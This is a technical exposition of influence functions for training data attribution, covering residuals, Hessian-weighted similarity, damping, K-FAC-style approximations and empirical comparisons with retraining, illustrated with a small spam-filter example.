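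The difference between a well-fitted and a badly fitted example can still be large. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of fish by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained image network, which amounts to logistic regression on the features computed by the earlier layers. They then searched for imperceptible changes to a training image that would make the retrained model misclassify test images. Altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs of a single dog. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77%. The next lowest probability for any training image was 90%, so the ambiguous image had more than twice the residual of any other.

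Barshan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their convolutional network for small photographs. The training images that ranked in the top five by plain influence for at least one test image had a mean probability of only 0.511. The network's loss gradients shrink as the fit improves, as they do in logistic regression.

### When an example with the same label does harm

Two examples with a positive Hessian-weighted similarity $h_{ab}$ reduce each other's loss if they have the same label and increase it if they do not. These effects reverse when $h_{ab}$ is negative, which can happen even if the examples share features.

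Suppose we train a spam filter on 28 emails with no ridge penalty. The model has an intercept and two features, which record whether an email contains the word "free" and whether it contains "winner".

| Words in the email | Emails | Spam | Predicted probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "free" only | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "winner" only | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| both | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

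The fitted intercept is −2.20 and each word has a weight of 2.20, which reproduces the observed share of spam in every row. Let a be a spam email that contains only "free" and b a spam email that contains only "winner". Their feature vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so their plain inner product is 1. Their Hessian-weighted similarity is negative:

$$NH=\begin{pmatrix}3.8&1.9&1.9\\1.9&1.9&0.9\\1.9&0.9&1.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_{ab}=x_a^\top(NH)^{-1}x_b=-\frac{9}{38}\approx-0.237.$$

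Both residuals are 0.5, so the influence of a on b is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.237) = −0.059. According to the formula, the first spam email makes the model worse at recognising the second.

Retraining without a confirms this. Only one in three of the remaining emails containing just "free" is spam, so the weight on "free" falls to 1.89. Emails with both words still need a high predicted probability, so the weight on "winner" rises to 2.52. The intercept falls to −2.37, but by less than the weight on "winner" rises, so the predicted probability for b increases from 0.5 to 0.537 and its loss falls by 0.071.

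If b were one of the legitimate emails that contain only "winner", the influence of a on it would be +0.059 and the removal effect +0.077. The spam email a lowers the loss on a legitimate email and raises it on another spam email because, when an email contains both words, the model splits the evidence between their two weights.

Koh and Liang observed similar reversals in the classifier for dogs and fish, which they trained on 900 images of each. For a test photograph of a fish, training images of either class could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful were dogs. In a support vector machine whose kernel depends on the distance between images in pixel space, fish close to the test image were mostly helpful and dogs were mostly harmful. So how well label agreement predicts the sign of the influence depends on the features and the model.

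### What each factor contributes

Koh and Liang compared the full formula with versions that leave out some of its factors, to find out how much each factor matters. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of digit images. They then used each version to compute the influence of the training images on an arbitrary test image, a 7. Other test images gave similar results.

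Without $q_a$, the factor for the error on the training image, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already fits. Their influence should have been close to zero, because they have almost no effect on the model's parameters, however much they resemble the test image.

Without the inverse Hessian, the similarity is the plain inner product $x_a^\top x_b$. Pixel values are never negative, so this product is never negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign of the score. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 then appears helpful and every 1 appears harmful. The full formula identified many training 7s as harmful. Koh and Liang show one of them, which is very dissimilar to the test image under the model and lowers the predicted probability that the test image is a 7.

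Leaving out both factors reduces the score to the plain inner product times the label agreement and the error on the test image. The resulting scores were far from those of the full formula. Using this score is close to the common practice of explaining a prediction by its nearest neighbours, because ranking images by inner product is the same as ranking them by distance when all images have the same norm.

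Koh and Liang's influence scores include the error on the test image, $q_b$. For a single test image, $q_b$ scales every score equally, so it cannot change which training images rank highest. It does affect comparisons of influence across test images.

The comparison shows that the full formula gives different answers from its simpler versions. Leave-one-out tests are a separate check of whether those answers are closer to the effects of retraining.

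If the features are non-negative, as pixel values are, and $H^{-1}$ has no negative entries, then $h_{ab}$ cannot be negative and the labels always determine the sign of the influence.

This condition almost never holds. With non-negative features, H has no negative entries. If $H^{-1}$ has none either, each off-diagonal entry of $HH^{-1}$ is a sum of non-negative products. That sum is zero, so every product in it must be zero. One of those products is $H_{ij}$ times a diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$, which is positive, so $H_{ij}=0$. H must therefore be diagonal, which for images would mean that no training image has two non-zero pixels.

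The label-agreement rule in this section describes a's effect on b. Heo and colleagues prove a sign rule that looks similar, but it describes how two training examples interact in their joint effect on a separate loss.

### How the Hessian depends on the fit

In linear regression, every example contributes $x_ix_i^\top$ to the curvature, whatever its target. Logistic regression multiplies this contribution by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which has a maximum of 0.25 at $p_i = 0.5$ and approaches zero as the prediction becomes more confident. In the spam example, the four emails with only "free" contribute more curvature in total than the ten emails with both words (4 × 0.25 = 1 versus 10 × 0.09 = 0.9).

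The similarity between two examples therefore depends on how confident the model is about all the others. With the same features, the Hessian-weighted similarity of the two spam emails would be −0.357 instead of −0.237 if the model gave every email a probability of 0.5.

The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ depends on the model's confidence but not on whether the model is right. An example with label 0 and a predicted probability of 0.99 has a residual of −0.99, almost the largest possible in magnitude, but a curvature weight of only 0.0099. Such an example contributes strongly to the gradient but does little to limit how far the parameters move when we delete another example.

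When the classes are nearly separable (some weighted sum of the features is high for almost every example with label 1 and low for almost every example with label 0), the model can be confident about nearly all the data. If they are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, the average loss has no minimum, because scaling up parameters that separate the classes always reduces it. There are then no trained parameters at which to evaluate the influence formula. Adding a penalty gives the loss a minimum, but the data contribute little curvature there, so the ridge term βI supplies most of the curvature in many directions. In those directions the inverse Hessian acts like division by β, so their contribution to the similarity is the plain inner product divided by Nβ.

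The ridge term does not dominate in every direction. Suppose there are two features. The first is 1 for examples with label 1 and −1 for examples with label 0, so it separates the classes perfectly. The second is 0.1 for half of each class and −0.1 for the other half, so it carries no information about the label. With β = 0.001, the fitted weights are about 5.2 and 0, the model assigns each example's correct label a probability of about 0.995, and every example has a curvature weight of about 0.0052.

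Along the first feature, the data contribute a curvature of 0.0052, which is five times β. Along the second, they contribute 0.0052 × 0.1² = 0.00005, a twentieth of β, so the ridge term dominates. At the minimum, the residuals' contribution to the gradient along the first feature must cancel the penalty's. Reducing β therefore makes the residuals smaller, and the curvature weights shrink with them.

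### Leverage and deletion

Deleting a also removes its curvature, $p_a(1-p_a)x_ax_a^\top$. As in linear regression, we can account for this with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Write $w_a=p_a(1-p_a)$. One Newton step that uses the Hessian of the remaining examples changes b's logit by

$$-\frac{h_{ab}\,r_a}{1-w_ah_{aa}}.$$

$w_ah_{aa}$ is the leverage of $a$ in logistic regression. The same formula is exact in linear regression, where the weight is 1, because the Hessian does not depend on the parameters. In logistic regression, changing the parameters changes the probabilities of the remaining examples and therefore their curvature weights, so one Newton step is only an approximation.

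In the spam example, a has a leverage of 0.191. The influence formula predicts that deleting a will raise b's logit by 0.118, and the correction for leverage increases this to 0.146. Retraining without a raises the logit by 0.148. Most of the error in the first-order estimate of the logit therefore comes from ignoring a's own curvature.

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) applies the same correction to an example's influence on its own loss. Without the correction, the self-influence is

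$$r_a^2h_{aa}=\frac{r_a^2}{w_a}\times w_ah_{aa}.$$

With the correction, we divide this by $1-w_ah_{aa}$. Since $w_a=q_a(1-q_a)$ and $r_a^2=q_a^2$, the ratio $r_a^2/w_a$ simplifies to $q_a/(1-q_a)$, the model's odds against the example's label. Self-influence is therefore leverage multiplied by these odds. It is about a hundredth of the leverage when the label has a probability of 0.99, and 99 times the leverage when the probability is 0.01. This helps explain why self-influence is good at finding wrong labels.

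In the spam example, the model gives a even odds, so a's self-influence equals its leverage, 0.191. The corrected estimate is 0.236, and retraining without a raises the loss on a by 0.268. The remaining gap is wider than for b's logit because the estimate also treats a's loss as linear in a's logit.

Leverage now depends on the model's predictions as well as the features. An example with unusual features can have low leverage if the model is confident about it, because its curvature weight is then small. *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes Pregibon's change of variables, which makes the connection with linear regression explicit. We multiply each feature vector by $\sqrt{w_i}$ and divide each residual by $\sqrt{w_i}$. This leaves $r_ar_bh_{ab}$ unchanged, and the diagonal of the hat matrix for the rescaled features gives the logistic leverages. We can then apply the diagnostics for linear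 regression, although they only approximate the effect of deleting an example.

### Other generalised linear models

The decomposition does not depend on the labels being 0 or 1. Linear, logistic and Poisson regression are all generalised linear models, in which a linear score $f_i=x_i^\top\theta$ determines the expected value of the target. Geertsema and Geertsema write their losses in a common form:

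$$\ell_i=A(f_i)-y_if_i+c(y_i).$$

The function $A$ differs between the models, and $c$ does not affect the fit. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $A'(f_i)-y_i$, where $A'(f_i)$ is the model's prediction. The gradient is therefore $-r_ix_i$ for every model, and the influence is again $r_ar_bh_{ab}$. The second derivative, $A''(f_i)$, replaces $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the Hessian.

| Model | Prediction | Curvature weight |
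|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $f$ | 1 |
| Logistic regression | $\sigma(f)$ | $\sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f))$ |
| Poisson regression | $e^f$ | $e^f$ |

Poisson regression models counts, such as the number of calls a helpline receives in an hour. The label-agreement rule does not apply to it, because a count can be above or below its prediction. Suppose the model predicts 2 calls for one hour and 5 arrive, and it predicts 4 for another hour and 3 arrive. The residuals are 3 and −1, and their product is −3, so if $h_{ab}$ is positive, each hour raises the loss on the other.

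A confident prediction in logistic regression contributes almost no curvature, whereas in Poisson regression an hour with 100 predicted calls contributes 100 times the curvature weight of an hour with one predicted call.

The common form requires the canonical link, the relation between score and prediction that makes the derivative of the loss equal to prediction minus target. Other models use a different link. The probit model, for example, uses the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. The gradient is then still a number times the feature vector, so influence still separates into a factor for each example and a similarity. But that number is the residual multiplied by a term that depends on the score, and the curvature weight can depend directly on the target.

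## How the inverse Hessian changes similarity

In the product $r_ar_bh_{ab}$, the inverse Hessian affects only the similarity $h_{ab}$. It gives less weight to features that matter in many training examples and more weight to features that matter in few. This can reverse the sign of the similarity, as it did for the two spam emails. Inverting the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation, so researchers replace the inverse with a matrix that takes less computation, or leave it out. Whether this makes the scores worse depends on what researchers use them for.

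### Similarity along each eigenvector

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has p perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_p$, which we can take to have length 1. Multiplying $v_k$ by H only rescales it. The scale factor is the eigenvalue $\mu_k$, which is the curvature of the training loss in that direction. The inverse Hessian has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $1/\mu_k$. Splitting the two feature vectors into their components along the eigenvectors gives

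$$x_a^\top H^{-1}x_b=\sum_{k=1}^p\frac{(v_k^\top x_a)(v_k^\top x_b)}{\mu_k}.$$

Without the denominators, this sum would be the plain inner product of a and b. A term is positive if a and b have components of the same sign along $v_k$. Dividing by $\mu_k$ gives less weight to directions of high curvature.

In least squares, the eigenvalue is the average squared component of the training examples:

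$$\mu_k=v_k^\top Hv_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(v_k^\top x_i)^2.$$

(Logistic regression weights each square by $p_i(1-p_i)$.) When $\mu_k$ is large, many examples have large components along $v_k$, and together they constrain the parameters in that direction. Deleting a then barely moves the parameters along $v_k$, so it matters little whether b also has a component along it. When $\mu_k$ is small, a may be one of the few examples with a sizeable component along $v_k$, and deleting it moves the parameters much further for the same gradient.

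The average of $(v_k^\top x_i)^2/\mu_k$ over the training set is therefore 1 for every k. So all directions contribute equally to the average leverage, which is why the leverages in least squares add up to p. In the plain inner product of an example with itself, direction k contributes $\mu_k$ on average, so a few directions of high curvature can dominate.

### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

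Suppose a least-squares model has two uncorrelated features with mean zero. The average square of the first is 4 and that of the second is 0.25, so the eigenvectors lie along the two features and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25. Take three examples:

$$x_a=(2,1),\qquad x_b=(3,-1),\qquad x_c=(0.5,1).$$

By plain inner product, a is more similar to b (6 − 1 = 5) than to c (1 + 1 = 2). The Hessian-weighted values reverse the order:

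$$x_a^\top H^{-1}x_b=\frac64-\frac1{0.25}=-2.5,\qquad x_a^\top H^{-1}x_c=\frac14+\frac1{0.25}=4.25.$$

Examples a and b agree on the first feature, where large values are common, but disagree on the second, where a typical value is 0.5 and both examples are a distance of 1 from zero.

We get the same numbers if we first divide each feature component by the square root of its eigenvalue, that is, multiply by $H^{-1/2}$, and then take plain inner products. The three examples become (1, 2), (1.5, −2) and (0.25, 2), and the first has inner products of −2.5 with the second and 4.25 with the third. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening, after white noise, because it gives every direction the same average square.

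The distance between two whitened examples is their Mahalanobis distance, provided that the features have mean zero, so that H is their covariance matrix. Its square is

$$D_{ab}^2=(x_a-x_b)^\top H^{-1}(x_a-x_b).$$

Here $D_{ab}^2$ is 16.25 and $D_{ac}^2$ is 0.56, whereas the ordinary squared distances are 5 and 2.25. Expanding the square and rearranging gives

$$x_a^\top H^{-1}x_b=\tfrac12\left(x_a^\top H^{-1}x_a+x_b^\top H^{-1}x_b-D_{ab}^2\right).$$

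Two examples therefore have a large Hessian-weighted similarity when both have high leverage and they lie close together in Mahalanobis distance.

### Damping

Small eigenvalues make the similarity hard to estimate because their reciprocals are large. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.0001 and we estimate 0.0002, we halve a term that may dominate the sum. If any eigenvalue is zero, H has no inverse.

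Damping adds δI to the Hessian, with δ > 0. The eigenvectors stay the same, but each denominator changes from $\mu_k$ to $\mu_k+\delta$, which multiplies the weight of direction $k$ by $\mu_k/(\mu_k+\delta)$. With δ = 1, the first direction in the example keeps 80% of its undamped weight and the second keeps 20%.

| Damping δ | Similarity of a and b | Similarity of a and c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | 4.25 |
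| 0.25 | −0.59 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The similarity of a and b turns positive at δ = 0.5. Above δ = 2.25, b becomes more similar to a than c is. With heavy damping, $(H+\delta I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\delta$, so the last row is close to the plain inner products, 5 and 2, divided by 100.

The choice of δ can therefore change whether an example appears to help or harm. Unlike a ridge penalty used in training, damping added afterwards changes what the score estimates. It has the same effect as a penalty of $\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$, which leaves the minimum at $\hat\theta$ but keeps the retrained parameters near it. The damped score estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining with this penalty. The penalty matters most in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

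A pseudo-inverse replaces $1/\mu_k$ with zero for every eigenvalue $\mu_k$ below a cutoff and leaves the other terms unchanged. Nearly flat directions therefore get no weight, whereas damping gives them the largest weight, about $1/\delta$.

### From the exact Hessian to the identity matrix

For a deep network, loss gradients replace feature vectors in the sum over eigenvectors. The exact Hessian of a network with a million parameters has $10^{12}$ entries. Koh and Liang's iterative method avoids building it but can need thousands of steps. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which can make an example's self-influence negative.

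Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, split the usual route to a cheaper matrix into successive approximations. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Let $u_{ik}$ be the network's output k for example i, $J_i$ the matrix whose rows are the output gradients (the derivatives of each output with respect to all parameters), and $C_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to an output is minus the residual, so the chain rule gives

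$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_iJ_i^\top C_iJ_i}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix}}-\frac1N\sum_i\sum_kr_{ik}\nabla^2u_{ik}.$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix drops the second sum, which contains the curvature of the network's outputs. That sum is small when the residuals are small, and zero when the outputs are linear in the parameters, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian for linear and logistic regression. Because $C_i$ has no negative eigenvalues for these losses, neither does the Gauss-Newton matrix. But the Gauss-Newton matrix has the same dimensions as the Hessian and takes as much computation to invert.

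The second approximation keeps one block of the Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer and sets the entries that link different layers to zero. We can then invert each block separately. The blocks are still large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries.

K-FAC approximates each block with two much smaller matrices. A weight's gradient is its input times the backpropagated error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer output that the weight helps compute. K-FAC averages the products of pairs of inputs in one matrix and the products of pairs of errors in another, then multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second. The result would equal the Gauss-Newton block if inputs and errors were statistically independent. For the layer described above, K-FAC needs only two matrices of a million entries each.

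Suppose a weight's input is 1 for half of the examples and 3 for the rest, and its backpropagated error also has size 1 for half and 3 for the rest. Both average squares are 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature for that weight as 5 × 5 = 25. The actual average squared gradient is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 if large inputs coincide with large errors, and 9 if they coincide with small errors.

EK-FAC corrects this by replacing each eigenvalue of the K-FAC matrix with the average squared component of the gradients along the corresponding eigenvector, which takes a second pass over the data. It keeps the K-FAC eigenvectors, so it can't correct any errors in them.

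| Matrix | Curvature that it keeps | What it drops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | all | nothing | inverting a p × p matrix, or many iterations |
| Gauss-Newton | curvature of the loss in the outputs | curvature of the network itself | the same |
| Gauss-Newton blocks | the same, within each layer | links between layers | inverting one large matrix per layer |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's eigenvectors, with measured eigenvalues | interactions between those eigenvectors | two passes over the data, two small matrices per layer |
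| K-FAC | separate averages for inputs and errors | the dependence between inputs and errors | one pass, two small matrices per layer |
| Identity | none | all curvature | no fitting, only the gradients |

With the identity matrix, the score is the plain inner product $g_b^\top g_a$. A step of stochastic gradient descent on example a, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by $-\eta g_a$, which lowers b's loss by about $\eta\,g_b^\top g_a$. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up these reductions over training, using saved copies of the model (checkpoints). With only the final checkpoint and a constant learning rate, this sum is a multiple of the plain inner product.

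The difference between the identity and the inverse Hessian is partly a difference in time. Suppose we delete a and resume gradient descent from $\hat\theta$ in small steps. If the loss is quadratic and we ignore a's own curvature, the parameters have moved along $v_k$ by

$$\frac1N\,(v_k^\top g_a)\,\frac{1-e^{-\mu_kt}}{\mu_k}$$

after a training time t, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At first the fraction is about t in every direction, so the shift is proportional to $g_a$ and the effect on b's loss is proportional to the plain inner product. Later, the gradients of the other examples push back, soonest where the curvature is high, and the fraction approaches $1/\mu_k$. For eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25, the parameters have covered 98% of the final distance in the first direction at t = 1, but only 22% in the second. The identity matrix thus describes the start of retraining,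 and the inverse Hessian describes its end.

### Normalised scores

Whatever matrix we choose, a training example with a very large gradient can score highly for almost any b. Write $\tilde g=H^{-1/2}g$ for a whitened gradient. The influence of a on b is

$$\frac1N\,\lVert\tilde g_b\rVert\,\lVert\tilde g_a\rVert\cos(\tilde g_b,\tilde g_a),$$

and the self-influence of a is $\lVert\tilde g_a\rVert^2/N$. The relative measure of Barshan and colleagues (RelatIF), which divides by the square root of the self-influence, therefore cancels $\lVert\tilde g_a\rVert$ and, for a fixed b, ranks training examples by the cosine alone. A second version divides by the length of the parameter shift, $\lVert H^{-1}g_a\rVert$, with a similar effect. With the identity matrix in place of H, both versions rank by the ordinary cosine similarity of the gradients.

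In linear and logistic regression, $\tilde g_a=-r_aH^{-1/2}x_a$. Dividing this by its length leaves only the sign of $r_a$ and the direction of the whitened features, so high-loss outliers no longer score higher just because their residuals are large. Suppose an outlier has a residual of 0.9 and whitened features of length 5, at a cosine of 0.3 to those of b, while a well-fitted example has a residual of 0.1 and a length of 1.5, at a cosine of 0.9. The outlier's score is ten times as large before normalising (0.9 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.35, compared with 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.135), but only a third as large afterwards (0.3, compared with 0.9).

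A normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. An example that the model fits almost perfectly can have a cosine of 1 with b, even though removing it would change almost nothing.

### How the approximations compare with retraining

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more faithful matrix gives better scores. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and length of training. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained 50 networks on each half with different random seeds, and averaged the results for each test image. They then summed the influence scores of the images in each half and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the retraining averages.

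The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave the best results, followed by the Gauss-Newton blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Approximate inverses that were further from undoing multiplication by the exact Hessian generally had lower correlations. The gaps between the methods grew with depth and narrowed as training approached convergence.

The next table shows how much of the total difference between the exact Hessian and K-FAC came from each approximation, as a percentage, in a network of depth 8 after short and long training.

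| Approximation | Error, 10 epochs | Lost correlation, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Lost correlation, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs, leaving out the network's own curvature, as the Gauss-Newton matrix does, accounted for very little of the matrix error but most of the lost correlation. The residuals are still large at that stage, and they multiply the omitted term. After 1,000 epochs, the omission reduced the correlation only slightly, and most of the remaining drop came from ignoring the links between layers and from K-FAC's eigenvalues.

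The study's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost correlation to K-FAC's approximate eigenvalues. In the detailed results, they account for most of the error in five of the eight settings. They account for only 18% to 46% of the lost correlation.

Hong and colleagues computed a pseudo-inverse that ignores eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. They used no damping and did not vary the cutoff, so the results might differ under the damping that is usual in larger networks. They also did not test the identity matrix, so their experiment can't show whether K-FAC is better than using no curvature.

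### What the highest-scoring sentences have in common

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did include the identity matrix in their study of language models, *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not. They then checked whether the training sentences with the highest scores had the property. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

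The study compared the identity matrix, K-FAC, and the matrix from TrackStar (Chang et al., 2025), which averages $gg^\top$ over the gradients of training and test sentences. For each, the researchers compressed the gradients by random projection and ranked the training sentences by cosine similarity. To isolate the property, they also took each training sentence's score for the test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its score for an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself".

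For the largest model, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property reached 86% for quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"), 51% for two other constructions and only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, where the property was a mention of both entities (such as Warsaw and Poland), the share was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, while TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. The identity consistently did worst.

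Most of the other high-scoring sentences shared only part of the property with the test sentence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model under K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the cosine, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

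The scores may still be right about those sentences, since a sentence that mentions only Warsaw may help the model complete a sentence about Poland's capital. Retraining showed that the sentences with the property mattered as a group, but the researchers did not delete individual high-scoring sentences and retrain. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, so much of what the model knew must have come from elsewhere.

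Keyword search was also competitive. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on one other construction. It did worse on the remaining two constructions and on facts.

### The case for leaving out the Hessian

In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue that the plain inner product is often the better choice for deep networks. With too little damping, the Hessian may not be invertible, and with heavy damping it is close to a multiple of the identity anyway. Between these extremes, approximations of the inverse can be unstable, and their errors are hard to quantify. Yang and colleagues claim that the inner product reliably separates helpful training examples from harmful ones as long as the network is well trained, though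 not that it recovers the exact influence.

The first tests used artificial data. With a logistic regression on 150 points, ten of them mislabelled, the inner product ranked the points almost exactly as influence did. With a small network on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, influence mixed the mislabelled points with the correct ones, while the inner product still separated them.

They then trained a 34-layer image network on photographs, some of which real annotators had mislabelled. They scored each training image by its total effect on a validation set, deleted the 5% with the worst scores and retrained. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 80.90% with no deletion, 82.27% after deletion by inner product, 82.05% with LiSSA (the iterative method from Koh and Liang's work) and 81.26% with EK-FAC. On the dataset with the most labelling errors, deletion by EK-FAC reduced accuracy from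 85.66% to 83.25%. The inner product ran more than 100 times faster than LiSSA or EK-FAC.

The advantage over LiSSA is small, and LiSSA did better on two of the five datasets. Averaging the inner product over five randomly perturbed copies of the network gave the best result, 82.93%. TracIn with several checkpoints scored 80.07%, which suggests that gradients from early in training made the ranking worse.

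Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) give a second argument in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. The Hessian of a large network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a vast number close to zero, so damping dominates in most directions and the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity. The paper cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that observed this in language models, and a 2023 study by Kwon and colleagues in which LiSSA did no better than the identity on a model with 13 billion parameters.

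The damped inverse Hessian can be close to a multiple of the identity in most directions and still give different scores, because gradients are not spread evenly over the directions. Suppose the curvature matrix is the average of $gg^\top$ and has a million eigenvalues, of which ten are 100 times the damping and the rest are a ten-thousandth of it. Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the gradients in its direction, so the ten large directions contain 91% of the gradients' average squared length. They therefore supply 91% of an average example's similarity with itself under the identity matrix, but only 9% under the damped inverse, even though the damped inverse is almost exactly a multiple of the identity in all the other directions.

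Grünefeld and colleagues studied how to measure the uncertainty of a prediction, not training data attribution. Their measure was $g^\top\Sigma g$, where g is the gradient of a predicted probability and Σ is the covariance of the parameters, which an inverse Hessian can approximate. They trained a language model to sort posts from 20 online discussion groups and estimated the curvature of its last layer from different samples of posts. Ranking the test posts by uncertainty gave almost the same order with the identity matrix as with the full matrix, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The correlation was lower, between 0.920 and 0.962, for matrices estimated from posts on a single subject area, because each underestimated the uncertainty for its own subject. A matrix estimated from a representative sample had a slightly higher correlation than the identity, at 0.984.

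Their main argument for the identity is therefore that a language model's training data is usually unavailable, so any curvature estimate must come from other text. Training data attribution doesn't usually have this problem, because it needs the training examples in order to score them. The reference matrix also included a damping term of 1, which moves it towards the identity.

$g^\top\Sigma g$ compares a gradient only with itself, so all its terms are positive and none can cancel. In the example with two features, the plain and Hessian-weighted self-similarities rank the three examples in the same order (b, a, c), but the plain inner product gets the comparison between pairs wrong. Using the identity in place of the inverse Hessian can also make uncertainty estimates less accurate. In a small nonlinear regression problem, estimates using the identity had a correlation of 0.73 with those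 from a reference method that takes far more compute, compared with 0.93 for estimates using the inverse Hessian.

### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results concern different tasks. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with retraining, while Yang and colleagues measured accuracy after deleting the worst-scoring images. To do well on the second task, a method only needs to rank harmful examples last. Mislabelled images have large residuals, which enlarge their gradients whichever matrix the method uses, and summing over a validation set averages out many differences in similarity. The plain inner product can therefore do well even if it orders the remaining examples badly.

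The matrix matters more in Sindlinger and colleagues' task. They wanted to find sentences with one specific property, and their cosine removes the size of the training example's residual, so the ranking depends mostly on similarity. This difference in task probably explains much of why K-FAC beat the identity in their experiments but EK-FAC lost to it in the photograph experiments, although no experiment has varied the task while holding the model and the damping fixed. Grünefeld and colleagues also cite two studies of language models, by Jaburi and colleagues and by Kowal and colleagues, in which scores without curvature worked about as well as more elaborate ones for tracing unwanted behaviour to training data.

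Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC consistently agreed with retraining better than K-FAC did, while Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues and used K-FAC for their main results. The two groups used different models, treatments of small eigenvalues and measures, and any of these differences could have caused the disagreement.

None of the four studies compares the identity with the exact Hessian on the same deep network, using retraining as the standard. Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence on estimating removal effects, and their results support keeping as much curvature as compute allows, at least in small networks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the plain inner product found mislabelled examples as well as the methods that need more compute.

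## From input features to network gradients

The logistic formula extends to a deep network if we replace each feature vector with an output gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. This replacement is needed because a deep network does not apply one fixed set of weights to its input features. The influence of a on b is still a product of two residuals and a Hessian-weighted similarity, but the similarity now depends on what the network has learned.

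### The chain rule

Take a network that sorts inputs into two classes with a single logit, $u_i=u(x_i;\theta)$. The loss depends on the parameters only through this logit, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p_i-y_i=-r_i$, as in logistic regression. Write $\psi_i=\nabla_\theta u_i(\hat\theta)$ for the output gradient. The chain rule gives

$$g_i=-r_i\,\psi_i,\qquad \frac1N\,g_b^\top H^{-1}g_a=r_a\,r_b\,h_{ab},\qquad h_{ab}=\frac1N\,\psi_a^\top H^{-1}\psi_b.$$

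In a linear model, $u_i=x_i^\top\theta$, so $\psi_i=x_i$ and we recover the earlier formula. Heo and colleagues make the same substitution in their interaction term, but with a different matrix in place of $H^{-1}$.

An entry of $\psi_i$ is large if a small change in the corresponding parameter would greatly change the logit for input i. The plain inner product of $\psi_i$ and $\psi_j$ is therefore large when the same parameter changes move the logits for inputs i and j in the same direction, even if the inputs look different.

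### Several classes

With m classes the network has m logits, and the residual $r_i$ becomes a vector: the label, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. With the output gradients as the rows of $J_i$, as before, the chain rule gives $g_i=-J_i^\top r_i$, and the influence of a on b is

$$r_b^\top K_{ba}\,r_a,\qquad K_{ba}=\frac1N\,J_bH^{-1}J_a^\top.$$

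The matrix between the two residual vectors is an m × m kernel. Its entry in row k and column l is the Hessian-weighted similarity between the gradients of b's logit for class k and a's logit for class l. If we replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity and drop the factor 1/N, the matrix becomes $J_bJ_a^\top$, the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is called empirical because it uses the gradients of one particular network, unlike the fixed kernel that describes an infinitely wide network.

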